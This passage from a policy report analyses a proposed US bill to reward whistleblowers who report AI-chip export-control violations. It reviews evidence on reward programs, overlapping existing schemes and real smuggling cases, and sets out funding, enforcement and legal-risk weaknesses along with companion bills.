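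Evidence from the False Claims Act suggests that larger rewards can bring in more whistleblower lawsuits without lowering their quality. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied appeals court rulings that raised the financial incentive to sue in some parts of the country but not in others. Where the incentive rose, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated them for longer and joined and settled a larger percentage of them. That percentage should have fallen if the extra money had mainly attracted opportunists.

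Deterrence is harder to study because nobody can count the frauds that did not happen. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies for which the SEC program changed little. Employees in the second group could already claim a reward, available in some states, if their company had defrauded a state pension fund that owned its shares. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies relative to the second group. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hit all companies equally after the financial crisis, but not of changes that affected one group more.

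Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu, in *The Deterrent Effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program on Financial Reporting Securities Violations*, also found that the program deterred accounting violations. Jacob Raleigh reached a similar conclusion about trading on secret company information in *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading*. Agreement among three studies strengthens the evidence, but all three concern American securities markets and two examine the same kind of misconduct. Grunewald, who relies on this research, calls the program's effect on violations "understudied".

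The largest estimate comes from Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Jetson Leder-Luis examined how Medicare spending on particular treatments changed after successful whistleblower lawsuits, using similar treatments as a comparison. The lawsuits recovered $1.9 billion, while the later savings came to nearly $19 billion. This suggests counting fines alone could badly understate the value of a reward program. But these were large, successful cases, and an average case would presumably deter less.

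Britain's financial regulators, however, reviewed the American programs in 2014 and found no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. Most of the studies above appeared later, and Britain has since become more receptive to rewards. In November 2025 its tax authority began offering informants 15 to 30 percent of the tax it recovers in serious cases. A more lasting objection is that money could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already feel a strong moral duty to report. *The Incentives Matrix* (Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, 2010) found this by asking more than 2,000 people how they would respond to illegal conduct at work under different legal rules. The questions were hypothetical, and no one's career was at stake. Still, some people who would report chip smuggling out of patriotism might dislike being treated as bounty hunters.

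### What carries over to export controls

The evidence on detection probably applies to export controls better than the evidence on deterrence. Smugglers, like accounting fraudsters, depend on people who see the paperwork. Foreigners also respond to American rewards. China was among the five countries outside the United States that sent the SEC the most tips in fiscal 2025, even though people there may face serious consequences for helping a foreign government.

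Deterrence depends more on who the violator is. Berger and Lee studied companies listed on American stock markets. These companies have assets to seize, auditors to satisfy and executives who want to keep working in the industry. TSMC, large server manufacturers and big cloud providers resemble them. A company that fears its staff might report a suspicious order has good reason to check the buyer more carefully, which would benefit BIS even if no one filed a tip.

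A reseller set up in Malaysia to move three shipments, by contrast, can dissolve before BIS proposes a fine, and its owners may never enter the United States. The threat of a whistleblower could still make its organizers trust each other less, but only if potential informants believe the US government can collect a fine. Even the SEC, which deals mostly with violators it can reach, paid nothing in one fiscal 2025 case to a whistleblower who had saved investigators significant time, because the agency had collected nothing. The estimate of 12 to 22 percent is therefore a poor guide to how many fewer chips would reach China.

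### The rewards that already exist

Someone who reports chip smuggling today may already qualify for an award, but only if the smuggling also breaks another law.

The closest existing program belongs to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury Department's anti-money-laundering office. It covers violations of anti-money-laundering rules for banks and of US sanctions, which restrict dealings with particular people, companies and countries. In 2022 Congress set the award at 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and created a fund to pay for it. The program could cover a bank that ignored suspicious payments for smuggled chips, or a seller whose customer was on the Treasury's sanctions list. But most Chinese companies are not on that list. If an unsanctioned company in Shenzhen buys banned processors through a distributor, the sale may violate only export controls.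 FinCEN can sometimes pay for a related export-control case, but only if there is first a qualifying case under the laws its program covers.

The Justice Department's Criminal Division started a three-year pilot program in August 2024 that pays for tips about certain corporate crimes out of forfeited property. A whistleblower can receive up to 30 percent of the first $100 million in net proceeds. In May 2025 the department expanded the program to cover sanctions offenses and trade and customs fraud, but not export-control violations as such. The pilot has one advantage for smuggling cases, which is that seized servers can fund an award even if the smuggler never pays a fine. But awards are entirely discretionary, and the department can end the program without asking Congress.

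The SEC's whistleblower program can pay people who report that a company misled its American investors about illegal sales. An employee of Nvidia or of a listed server manufacturer might qualify, although the award would come from the penalty for deceiving investors, not from any BIS fine. An employee of a private distributor in Kuala Lumpur usually would not qualify.

The whistleblower bill would fill the gap between these programs by paying for reports of export-control violations even when no other law was broken. The gap is widest for people at foreign intermediaries, who are often closest to the diversion. Whistleblowers would also no longer need to work out whether a shipment involved a sanctioned buyer, a dishonest bank or a misled shareholder to know whether they could be paid.

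### Lawsuits as an alternative

Under all these programs, the whistleblower depends on an agency to act. Grunewald mentions that the bill could exist alongside qui tam suits, in which a private person sues a violator on the government's behalf and keeps a share of the money. The main American example is the False Claims Act of 1863. The whistleblower files the complaint under seal, so the accused company does not learn of it while the Justice Department investigates. If the department takes over the case, the whistleblower normally receives 15 to 25 percent. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone for 25 to 30 percent. According to Grunewald, qui tam cases brought in about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion that the government recovered under the act in 2022.

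The False Claims Act rarely helps with chip smuggling because it covers cheating the government out of money. A smuggler who sells servers to a Chinese company has usually not billed the government for anything, and a fine that BIS might impose is not yet a debt that the smuggler has avoided. Congress would have to create a separate right to sue over export violations.

Such a right would protect whistleblowers from an agency that is too busy, or too cautious about relations with Beijing, to pursue a good case. But it would let private people start cases that could expose intelligence sources or upset negotiations with the countries whose help BIS needs. The government could ask a court to dismiss those suits, though it would first have to spend time on them. A private plaintiff would also find it no easier than BIS does to collect from a shell company in Malaysia.

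The constitutionality of qui tam suits is also in doubt. In September 2024, a federal judge in Florida ruled in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* that a whistleblower who sues for the government exercises the power of a federal officer without being appointed as the Constitution requires. Several federal appeals courts had earlier upheld such suits. The government joined the whistleblower in asking the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit to reverse the ruling, and the court heard arguments in December 2025. Its decision would bind only the federal courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, so only the Supreme Court could settle the question nationally. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act avoids the problem because a whistleblower would only supply information, and the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to bring a case.

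## Where the program could fail, tested on real cases

The bill has few public critics. The House Foreign Affairs Committee recorded one vote against H.R. 6322 in April, but its summary does not name the member or give a reason. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed a separate bill, the Chip Security Act, in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). No chipmaker, trade association or export lawyer appears to have taken a public position on whistleblower rewards. One likely reason is that the whistleblower bill would not require companies to install, license or report anything.

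Its supporters have not pushed it hard either. FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) asked congressional leaders to put five measures into the annual defense bill, and whistleblower rewards were not among them. The signers included the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had endorsed the whistleblower bill.

Most of the published objections come from Grunewald, who supports the bill and answers them in the same article. No opponent has yet tested those answers.

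### Violators who cannot pay

Whistleblowers receive a share of the fine BIS collects, but many chip smugglers are small resellers in places like Singapore or Malaysia that have no property in the United States. BIS can fine such a company, but it would usually need a foreign government's help to collect, and the reseller may not have the money anyway. Grunewald considers this the most serious objection and the hardest to predict. If the objection is right, BIS will receive good tips about resellers but will rarely pay awards except in cases against large companies.

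The best-known Singapore case fits that pattern. In February 2025, Singaporean authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million to China. The servers came from the American manufacturers Dell and Super Micro and passed through Singaporean companies on their way to Malaysia (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). By mid-November 2026, Singapore had charged five people and six companies (EconoTimes, *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case*, 2026). The alleged offenses include fraud, false representation and money laundering. The fifth defendant, Shi Bingzhe, faces 41 charges (Tan, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, 2026). No court appears to have reached a verdict.

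If the bill had been law in 2024 and a bookkeeper at one of these companies had sent BIS the invoices that summer, the bookkeeper would have qualified as a whistleblower with original information. BIS would have had 60 days to judge the report credible and open an investigation. But an award would still have required a BIS fine, and the case does not seem to have produced one. Singapore is prosecuting under its own laws, and the US government will not receive any fines its courts impose. Singapore's police have also seized S$56 million in assets (a little over US$40 million) that BIS might otherwise have tried to reach. The House bill's provision for related actions covers only cases that US government bodies bring, so the bookkeeper would have received no award for helping to expose a very large diversion.

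Grunewald replies that many companies in the supply chain do have property or business in the United States. Super Micro has its headquarters in California, and TSMC has too much American business to ignore a fine. For example, the German engineering company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million over $72 million in sales to Huawei (Morales 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). If a whistleblower had started that case and the whole sum had counted as a fine under the export-control law, the award would have been $3.6 million to $10.8 million.

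This reply works when a tip leads to a company that can pay. The bookkeeper could have earned an award if the invoices had helped prove that an American supplier knew where its servers were going. But the charges of false representation suggest that the smugglers deceived the suppliers, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine a company that did not know. The House bill's $100 million reserve would not help, because an award of 30 percent of the fine is zero if no fine is collected. To reward the bookkeeper, Congress would need a different formula, such as a fixed payment for a tip that stops a shipment.

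### Prison and forfeiture instead of a fine

When American authorities can reach a smuggler, they often bring criminal charges. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) compares five such prosecutions. In one of the larger recent cases, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the California company EarthMade Computer, on October 1, 2026. A grand jury had indicted him for smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). He has not been convicted.

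Prosecutors allege that EarthMade bought the servers in 2023 and 2024 using false documents about who would use them, and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore. EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). An accounts clerk might well have questioned why shipping companies were paying for the cargo.

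Suppose that clerk had reported the payments under the bill and a jury later convicted Lui. The court could impose a prison term, forfeiture and a criminal fine. Lui is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. Only the first charge falls under the Export Control Reform Act, which sets a maximum criminal fine of $1 million per violation. If the court imposed and collected that maximum, the clerk's award under the Senate-passed bill would be $100,000 to $300,000. Under the House bill the clerk might get nothing, because that bill requires a fine of more than $1 million. General sentencing law allows larger fines based on a defendant's gains, but it is unclear whether those would count as fines under the export-control law.

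The forfeiture could be far larger, and neither bill would give the clerk a share of it.

BIS could also bring its own civil case. For one alleged order alone, of 27 servers costing about $7.6 million, the maximum civil fine would be about $15.2 million and the award $1.5 million to $4.6 million. But if prosecutors had already taken Lui's assets, there might be little left to pay BIS. The size of the clerk's award would then depend on which agency collected first. Congress could fix the bill by allowing forfeited money to go into the Fund and giving whistleblowers a share of it, as the Justice Department's pilot program does for other crimes.

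### Employees who bypass their company

TSMC can pay a large fine, so its chips for Huawei raise a different problem. Suppose the bill had been law, and an engineer in Taiwan had realized the chips were for Huawei before TechInsights examined one. If the engineer had gone straight to BIS, the information would have been original, and the engineer could have earned the award of more than $150 million that Grunewald estimates.

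If the engineer had told TSMC's compliance department instead, the company might have reported the violation to BIS, as it did after TechInsights contacted it. The engineer's report would then not have counted as original under the Senate-passed bill, though the House bill's exception for original sources could have kept the engineer eligible for an award. The SEC can pay whistleblowers in this situation, but the Senate bill gives ordinary employees a strong reason not to tell their employer about violations.

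So far, even the engineer who went straight to BIS would have received nothing, because BIS does not appear to have announced a penalty against TSMC. Instead, BIS has barred chip factories since November 2026 from relying on a customer's specifications to judge how powerful a design is, according to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*.

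Rewards could also affect voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation to BIS, usually to get a lower penalty. BIS's regulations give credit only if the disclosure arrives before the government learns the same facts from someone else. A company that fears its staff might report first therefore has a reason to disclose quickly. But if employees go to BIS without telling anyone at work, the company may lose the credit before it knows about the problem, which makes internal investigations less worthwhile. BIS could see which effect is stronger by tracking the number of self-disclosures after the program starts.

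Leniency toward companies also makes awards smaller. Bosch avoided criminal prosecution after cooperating with the government, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. It paid $36 million, although BIS could have sought $144 million, twice the value of the sales. The discount may be good policy because it encourages cooperation, but it would also have reduced a whistleblower's award.

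### An empty Fund and a small staff

Fines fund the program, but it needs staff before it can produce any. Grunewald replies that BIS already brings in enough. Since 1996, civil and criminal export penalties have totaled a median of $13 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and in a few years they reached hundreds of millions.

This reply overlooks that the Fund would receive only the fines from whistleblower cases, however much BIS collects in others.

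The program needs start-up money for staff but mostly not for awards, because BIS collects the fine before it pays the whistleblower. If whistleblowers accounted for a tenth of the fines in a median year, the Fund would receive $1.3 million and have $1.04 million left after a 20 percent award. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), puts the average compensation of the BIS employees needed for that bill at $240,000 a year. The remaining money would pay for about four such employees.

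The Senate-passed bill partly solves the problem because its initial-funding clause would let the program open on BIS's existing budget. But the clause provides no new money, so BIS would have to take reviewers from other work or leave other posts unfilled. Read literally, the clause also stops requiring BIS to fund the program from that budget once the first deposits arrive, even if they are far too small to support it. BIS could still choose to use its ordinary budget after that, since investigating export violations is already its job.

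The House bill has an equivalent clause only for publicity costs. Its $100 million reserve would help only after whistleblower cases had brought in the money. At $13 million a year, collecting that much would take almost eight years, even if whistleblowers started every case and the Fund spent nothing.

The Congressional Budget Office does not appear to have published an estimate for H.R. 6322, the whistleblower bill. It expects a separate bill, the Chip Security Act, to change penalty revenue by less than $500,000 over a decade, because very few additional violators would face penalties. A similar forecast for H.R. 6322 would be a serious problem, because penalties have to fund the program.

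A shortage of staff would soon slow the reviews. If BIS received 1,000 reports a year, a small fraction of what the SEC gets, and needed 20 hours to check each one, the work would take about 11 full-time employees and cost $2.6 million. If one report in ten were credible, the bill would also require 100 new formal investigations a year. Overworked reviewers would have a reason to reject difficult reports, because calling a report credible commits the agency to an investigation. A sudden rise in rejections just before the 60-day deadline would be a warning sign that this was happening.

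Grunewald proposes hiring more people. H.R. 7003, which the House committee also approved in April, would let BIS recruit up to 25 technical experts. CBO's *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails* (2026) estimates the cost at $45 million through 2031. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and the experts would work on licensing as well as enforcement.

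### False and staged reports

A large reward might tempt someone to arrange a violation and then report it. Grunewald points out that this would rarely be profitable. If a group of conspirators pays a $10 million fine and one of them receives the maximum award, the group still loses $7 million. The scheme could work only if someone else paid the fine, for example if an employee steered an employer into an illegal sale.

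Grunewald knows of no case in other successful programs in which someone staged a violation to report it. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a well-staged violation would look like a real one. BIS could check whether the person who reported a sale had also introduced the customer or approved the order. If so, the Senate-passed bill would let the Secretary refuse to pay. The House bill would generally still require an award of at least 10 percent, unless the employee had obtained the information through a crime.

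False and exaggerated reports are more likely because they take so little effort to send. An employee of one reseller could accuse a competitor in the hope that BIS delays the competitor's shipments. The oath and the ban on repeat offenders would do little against an anonymous person abroad. The main safeguard is that BIS has to check a report before acting on it, which also depends on having enough staff.

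### Legal danger abroad

The people who know most about chip smuggling may be prosecuted at home for reporting it. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids people in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. China's Counter-Espionage Law, broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security, and espionage can carry a life sentence.

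The danger is lower in transit countries, but local law also offers whistleblowers less protection. Malaysia's Whistleblower Protection Act of 2010 protects people who report to Malaysian enforcement agencies. The Malaysian clerk who instead contacted BIS could not count on that protection.

American protection against retaliation may not cover them either. In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that the retaliation ban in the securities whistleblower law did not protect a Taiwanese compliance officer at a Chinese subsidiary of Siemens, because Congress had not clearly applied the ban abroad. The export-control bill lets foreigners claim awards, but it does not say that its own ban on retaliation applies outside the United States.

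Whistleblowers can reduce the risk by reporting anonymously through an American lawyer or by waiting until they have left the country. The SEC receives many tips from China despite similar dangers. BIS can probably expect some too, though more from former employees and people in transit countries than from current employees of Chinese buyers. Advertising the awards in China without an equally clear warning of the risk would be wrong.

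### An administration that does not want to enforce

A whistleblower who gives BIS evidence cannot make it impose a fine. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, accuses the administration of failing to enforce the controls on AI chips. In July 2026 she used a statutory power to demand information about their enforcement, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Scissors and Wong (2026) also accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit" in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

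Bosch's settlement and Lui's arrest show that the government still pursues some violators, but the Megaspeed case is less encouraging. BIS agents inspected the company's servers in 2025, and the case was still under investigation in November 2026, when the U.S. Department of Commerce issued the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026). The delay could reflect political caution or the difficulty of the case, and a whistleblower waiting for an award would have no way to tell which.

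The House bill's mandatory awards would not solve this problem, because they apply only after BIS has imposed a fine. Outsiders might not notice the problem either, because neither the Senate-passed bill nor Kean's June text requires BIS to publish how many reports it receives, investigates or rewards. The SEC gives Congress these figures every year. Requiring similar reporting from BIS would cost little and show whether credible reports were leading to fines.

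### What the companion bills would repair

Several other bills address weaknesses that rewards cannot fix. The House committee approved three of them in April alongside H.R. 6322. In March, it had approved the Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills proposed for the defense bill.

| Measure | What it would improve | What it would not fix |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 4505: more BIS officers abroad (approved 41–3) | Speed of checking tips in transit countries | Officers would still depend on host governments |
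| H.R. 5853: higher civil penalties (approved 44–0) | Awards in cases against companies that can pay | Shell companies would still pay nothing |
| H.R. 8202: ten years to bring a case (approved 44–0) | Slow cases, and those one administration ignores | Smugglers would have more time to hide assets |
| Chip Security Act: location checks | Detection of diversion without a witness | BIS would still need proof of who arranged it |

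The longer time limit could matter most if the current administration is reluctant to act. The government generally has five years to bring an export-control case, so the deadlines for violations from 2024 will start to pass in 2029. With a ten-year limit, a later administration could return to credible reports that this one had set aside, and the whistleblowers could still be paid.

Location checks would work well alongside tips. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including tracking signals and "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026), a writer with no legal background, sensibly points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a smuggler can prepare for regularly scheduled inspections. An employee at the data center could tell BIS when the servers were about to move.
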